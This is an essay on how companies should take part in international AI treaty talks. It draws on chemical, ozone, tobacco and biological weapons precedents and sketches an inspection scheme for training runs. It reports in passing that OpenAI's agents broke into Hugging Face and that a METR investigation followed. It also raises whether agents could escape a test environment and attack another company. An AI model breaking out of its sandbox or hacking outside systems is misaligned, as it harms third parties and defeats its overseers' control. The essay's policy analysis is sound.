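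| AI summits and UN talks | Guests, speakers and signatories | Hosts and signatories | None in the Paris Call | Warnings and policy plans, few checkable data | Soft promises on outside testing; secret drafts |

The chemical weapons and ozone treaties are the best precedents. Negotiators learned things from companies that they could not have found out alone, and the treaties still achieved much of what governments wanted. 3GPP's companies shared even more knowledge, but they also wrote their own patents into the standards.

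### What the better cases have in common

In the ozone talks, governments wrote the questions that experts answered. This matters because whoever chooses the questions can leave out awkward ones. In October 2023 Microsoft invited a group of scholars and former officials to its headquarters to discuss which international institutions might be models for AI. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects their case studies, which cover civil aviation, the particle physics laboratory CERN, nuclear inspections, climate science and banking. Independent experts wrote the studies, and Microsoft was open about its role. But a government that started from this list would not consider whether a tobacco-style firewall might help.

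Joint trials also helped, because they produced evidence that neither diplomats nor companies could have produced alone. Trials can show governments how to do something they already want to do, but they were not enough for the biological weapons protocol, which failed after a dozen encouraging trial visits.

Rival companies exposed one another's exaggerations when some of them stood to gain from the truth, as AT&T did when it found a substitute for a CFC solvent. Rivalry did not correct mistakes that every seller profited from, as with HFCs. Public records worked more slowly. 3GPP's open files did not stop companies from timing patents to meetings, but they let researchers discover the practice. Researchers cannot check the Paris Call in the same way because its drafts are secret.

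Eight cases cannot show which of these features mattered most, especially since the ozone treaty had nearly all of them at once.

### Cooperative industries had reasons to cooperate

A bigger problem with drawing lessons from the table is that the companies' interests had made the successes likely, whether or not the companies had a role in the talks. Chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons, so a ban cost them little, and DuPont could sell the gases that replaced CFCs. Governments gave both industries a working role, and both treaties did fairly well. Cigarette makers stood to lose customers and fought the treaty, and governments shut them out.

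Companies' stakes seem to explain more than the arrangements do in two comparisons. The ozone treaty allows a partial test, because the same panel dealt with industries in very different positions. Its work went well for circuit boards, where electronics firms could save money by switching, and badly for methyl bromide, where growers had no such incentive. In the biological weapons talks, negotiators had the chemical treaty as a model, but drug companies had more to fear for their secrets than chemical companies did and less to gain in trade, and they never became supporters.

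AI companies would gain or lose different things from each rule, so it makes sense to consider the rules separately. Reporting a large training run is a small burden for a big developer. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Microsoft has proposed advance notice of such runs and that Anthropic wants developers to report stolen model weights within 15 days. A rule that could delay a release is a bigger threat, because a month's delay might give a competitor the lead. Negotiators can expect companies to help with reporting rules, but should be much more careful about whose advice they take on rules that could delay releases.

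### How closely does AI resemble the earlier cases?

AI models, like many chemicals, are useful products with dangerous uses. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help repair the flaw or attack the hospital. Companies also hold most of the knowledge about these models. They built nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

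An AI company's secrets need more protection than a chemical plant's. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. American officials had the same worry about microbe samples. The computer chips used to train a model are more like a chemical plant's raw materials. They are expensive and easy to count, and they use a lot of electricity. An AI agreement could therefore keep track of chips the way chemical inspectors keep track of raw materials, but the weights should never leave the company's premises.

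Chemical inspectors coded samples to hide their source. This would help less with frontier AI, because a laboratory that received a model from one of five developers could probably guess whose it was. There is also less rivalry among the developers. Anthropic and Meta usefully contradict each other in public, but every developer would gain from a test that understated the risks of AI in general. Talks would therefore need companies with other interests, such as banks and airlines that use AI models, or a platform like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents have already attacked.

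Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty could put off inspections of some plants until its fourth year, but AI models change too much in four years for a similar delay. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing dual-use technologies* that older security treaties also had trouble keeping up with new technology. The US-Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals did not account for hypersonic weapons, and the ban on biological weapons has not kept up well with synthetic biology. They recommend an international body with strong technical staff, and suspect that good specialists may not want to join one that only polices compliance.

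The United States and China also treat their AI companies as national assets, which makes it harder to tell a company's views from its government's. But neither government simply does what its companies want. Daugirdas notes that China's 2021 crackdown on its digital platforms wiped out about a trillion dollars of their market value. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2026, an undersecretary told reporters that the company does not get to "make the rules".

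The chemical industry supported a treaty banning weapons it did not sell, whereas AI executives who ask for controls, such as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, are warning about their own products. Their warnings are more credible in one way, since they could cost the companies sales, but they also give the executives influence over the design of the controls. The selection problem also recurs. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call while Google and Meta did not, so the companies most willing to talk are a poor sample of those an agreement would have to bind.

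Wasil and colleagues compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological treaties and with export controls. They conclude that verification is essential, and that the leading AI powers may need permanent seats or extra votes, much as countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. Their advice is better on states than on companies, which they barely discuss. Some of their evidence is also weak. They credit the chemical treaty's challenge inspections with a crucial part in its success, although no government had requested one by October 2025. They blame the American rejection of the biological protocol on trade secrets in one passage and on weak verification in another. The American negotiator gave both reasons, and it matters which counted for more, because stricter inspections would improve verification but put trade secrets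 at greater risk.

### Different tasks call for different arrangements

IISD's *Three key principles for fairer and more effective private sector involvement* argues that no single design for business participation suits every negotiation. The same is true within a single negotiation, because setting a limit, answering a technical question and designing a test are different tasks.

Governments should set the limits themselves, for example on when a model is too dangerous to release. The full tobacco firewall would be hard to justify for AI, because most of what AI companies sell is useful and their interests do not always conflict with the public's. But its rule on delegations would suit AI talks. No government would send a developer's employees to negotiate for it, and every participant, including state delegates, would declare any ties to developers over the previous five years. The climate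 talks have no such rule, and hundreds of company staff attend them on government badges.

The ozone model would suit technical questions. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first assessment in July 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares the panel favourably with that June's G7 summit, where technology executives sat at the table with heads of state. Finlay is not hostile to the industry, and runs the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. The panel could set up committees on subjects such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and appoint company engineers to them as individuals. It would first need to adopt the ozone panel's rules on when a member must step aside.

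Standards bodies are good at bringing together the engineers needed to develop test methods. But companies may prefer a test their own products pass, as the old machine test for cigarette tar made "light" brands look better than they were. Microsoft describes AI governance as three layers, in which national law and international rules both build on industry standards. If those standards are weak, the laws and rules built on them will be weak too, so government laboratories should try out a test before anyone adopts it. China already takes standards bodies seriously. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes Arnaud Taddei, who works for the chipmaker Broadcom and chairs an ITU study group. He complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have organized themselves".

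ICANN's design would be the hardest to apply to AI. Its openness is a real advantage, and Alexander, in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, defends open forums like it against moving digital policy into the UN. Alexander once worked on technology policy at the US Commerce Department, which supervised ICANN. But AI has nothing like the root zone, which gives ICANN its power over registries. A similar body for AI could also let developers veto their own rules, as registries and registrars together can at ICANN.

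### The New York University proposals

In September, the same New York University centre, the Center on International Cooperation, followed its earlier brief with *Tech at the Table* (2026). The paper observes that companies already take part in international AI governance but that nobody has defined how. It proposes three principles for deciding in advance who participates, why, how institutions use their contributions and what accountability follows.

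Under role-based participation, an institution admits a company for a stated purpose. A cloud provider might be admitted to explain how data centres record chip use, but it would have no standing to comment on limits on model releases. Summit hosts currently invite famous chief executives, who can speak on any subject.

Reporting is independently assessable if someone other than the company can check it. Most current AI commitments would fail this test, because each developer sets its own risk limits and describes its own results. The chemical treaty would mostly pass, because it has inspectors. The ozone panel would partly pass. Its members' declarations are public, but much of what they know about costs comes from employers who keep it secret.

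Structural accountability, the least familiar of the three, builds consequences into the arrangement so that they do not depend on anyone's goodwill. For example, a company that gives a panel false data might automatically lose its seat. The main attraction, and also the main obstacle, is that governments would have to agree on the consequence before they knew which company it would affect.

The centre also surveyed 32 private-sector organisations, and a plurality thought that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes both for them and for the public. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt that business always opposes regulation, but acknowledges that the sample cannot establish what the private sector as a whole thinks. A plurality can be well under half, and firms that take the time to answer questions about accountability are probably friendlier to it than most. Few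 companies build frontier models, so most of the 32 are probably in other businesses. The survey is therefore very weak evidence of what Meta would accept.

### Government testers as independent experts

Negotiators are in a much better position if they can test a model than if they can only ask its maker about it. Several governments have set up institutes to test models, beginning with Britain and the United States, which agreed in April 2024 to work together. The institutes' scientists can measure what a model does when someone asks it to break into a network or plan a chemical synthesis. Tobacco regulators had to build this kind of knowledge slowly in their own laboratories. An institute can provide it to negotiators without a company taking part in the talks.

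The institutes still depend on access. An American executive order lets the government ask developers for up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the director of the National Security Agency alone has the final say on which models this covers, and that the benchmark for choosing them is classified. A classified benchmark is a poor basis for an international agreement because other governments cannot check it, though secrecy may be sensible for a test that would teach attackers something.

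Staff also move between the institutes and the companies. Jasmine Wang, for example, led a team at Britain's institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. These moves spread expertise, and banning them would make recruitment even harder, but they are a good reason for declarations to cover past jobs as well as current ones.

One institute's finding will not settle an international dispute. Suspicious governments would believe a result more readily if institutes in several countries ran the same test on the same model and published any disagreement. Chemical inspectors split disputed samples for a similar reason.

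### The OpenAI dismissals

Tests and inspections may still miss things that employees know. In two of the treaties that Wasil and colleagues studied, outsiders learned of the most serious violations from people rather than inspections. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, and Western governments learned its scale only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. So it matters whether an AI company's staff can safely talk to outsiders.

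OpenAI tested this question, perhaps unintentionally, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

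OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it has not published the details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

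The researchers give a different account. Korbak says communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had opened an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say she had access to the executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. They deny leaking to the press and say they stayed within their jobs. They also say OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigations while this one was under way.

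Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked in a letter dated 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. She also reports that OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

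Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and each side has an interest in its own version. If the report about the phones is accurate, OpenAI had a fair concern, because a company cannot protect secrets or investigate a leak when messages delete themselves. But if the rules were unfinished, employees could not have known exactly what was allowed. On either account, OpenAI set the terms on which its staff could talk to an independent investigator, and it could decide afterwards that someone had misused that channel.

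An international agreement should not depend on a channel like that. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss with inspectors without asking their employer, such as undeclared training runs or failures of monitoring. It could also forbid companies from punishing anyone who does so, and require inspectors to keep everything else confidential. Developers might offer little resistance, at least in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic both propose industry-wide legal protection for whistleblowers, and the three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups.

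### An illustration: declaring training runs and inspecting data centres

Suppose about twenty governments, including the United States and China, wanted companies to declare large training runs in advance and admit inspectors to data centres. No such negotiation exists, and the numbers below are invented, but the example shows how these arrangements might be combined.

| Stage | In the room | Outside the room |
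|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions | Officials and scientists from testing institutes | Developers, cloud companies, chipmakers, customers and campaigners answer in writing, in public |
| Running trials | Inspectors from several countries, an official of the host government and the volunteer company's engineers | Other companies and governments receive the report |
| Negotiating the text | Delegations without company staff, and expert panel members when delegates have questions | Companies and campaigners watch the main sessions and speak at hearings |
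| Checking compliance | Inspectors, a national official and the site's engineers | Governments judge the findings; the company can attach a reply |

The officials start by publishing their questions. How large must a training run be before it is worth declaring? What can an inspector measure without seeing a model's weights? How would a company hide a run? Developers will give the most detailed answers, and cloud companies and chipmakers can contradict those answers.

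The trials then need to test whether inspectors would catch a cheat, which the biological weapons trials did not do. The organisers could pick ten data centres and toss a coin for each to decide whether the company secretly runs an undeclared training job there. Inspectors who guessed would be right about at least nine of the ten sites only about once in a hundred attempts, so a score that good would be evidence that they can detect cheating. A company engineer could meanwhile play an industrial spy, as in the American chemical trial.

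The inspectors' main tool is a set of accounts like those chemical inspectors use. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 216 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The company records 150 million for declared training, 45 million for serving customers and 15 million for repairs and idle time, which leaves 6 million unexplained. If each chip averages 10^15 calculations a second and companies must declare any run above 10^26 calculations, a run just over the threshold needs about 28 million chip-hours, so the unexplained 6 million is far too little to hide one.

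A company could get around this in at least two ways. If it had five such sites, it could spread a run across them, since five gaps of 6 million add up to 30 million. Inspectors would therefore have to combine the accounts of all its sites. The company could also record secret training as service to customers. Inspectors could compare the records with customers' bills and with traffic between the chips, because large training runs usually keep thousands of chips exchanging data. But some modern training consists largely of a model generating answers and learning from the results, which can look a lot like serving customers. Trials would be needed to show how often inspectors would confuse the two.

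The negotiators could put the duty to declare in the treaty and the threshold in an annex. New techniques let companies train equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models. The parties could change the threshold every year on the panel's advice, under a procedure like the ozone treaty's. Large developers might lobby for a low threshold that burdens smaller rivals, while those rivals might lobby for a high one. Delegates should hear from both groups without including either in a delegation.

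Once the agreement is in force, inspectors visit on short notice and read the records on the company's own machines. START I, the nuclear arms treaty, let inspectors stay at certain sites around the clock and search every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. Inspectors at AI sites could similarly count chips at the gate as lorries deliver them, and so learn a site's capacity without walking through it. Wasil and colleagues also mention hardware that automatically alerts an international authority when it detects unauthorised code. That would spare companies many visits, but they and their governments would have to trust whoever built the hardware.

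If the accounts do not add up, the inspectors should be able to return without waiting for a government to ask. Governments can request challenge inspections under the chemical treaty but never have, which shows the risk of leaving that decision to them.

### What critics would say

In this design, delegations without company staff would still have written submissions, trial results, an expert panel and their own testers, which is more than most delegates have at climate talks. However, they would mostly get answers only to the questions they thought to ask. Officials might not have asked OpenAI, for example, whether its agents could escape a test environment and break into another company. An open call for evidence and a protected channel for company staff would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

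Others would say that giving companies any seat invites capture. They have a point, since refrigerant makers profited from HFCs despite the ozone panel's rules. But excluding companies does not prevent capture either. Drug companies had no seat in the biological weapons talks, and American negotiators still won terms that suited the companies. Nur Laiq, who co-wrote the New York University proposals, argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *ReGroup* that the UN should work with technology companies but needs strict rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. That seems right, provided the rules also apply to government delegates, because lobbyists can still reach ministers without attending the talks.

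The strongest objection is that governments would follow neither design. The United States opposes new global structures for AI, and China has its own agenda. Even at climate talks, several blocs refused to encourage a limit on guests. Wasil and colleagues note that bodies which decide by consensus tend to stall, as when Russia blocked updates to shared lists of controlled exports. Two-country treaties avoid that problem but can collapse when relations worsen. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, in February 2023, and better rules for companies would not have prevented this.

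But much of this work can start without Washington or Beijing. A few willing governments could run trials at data centres on their own territory, publish their delegates' interests and agree on test methods. The chemical trials began years before governments agreed on a treaty, so by then several of them already knew what an inspection involved. Governments could also start with AI incidents. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists sharing information about incidents among the main AI subjects at the 2026 G7 summit, and the United States and China have a narrow deal on the subject.
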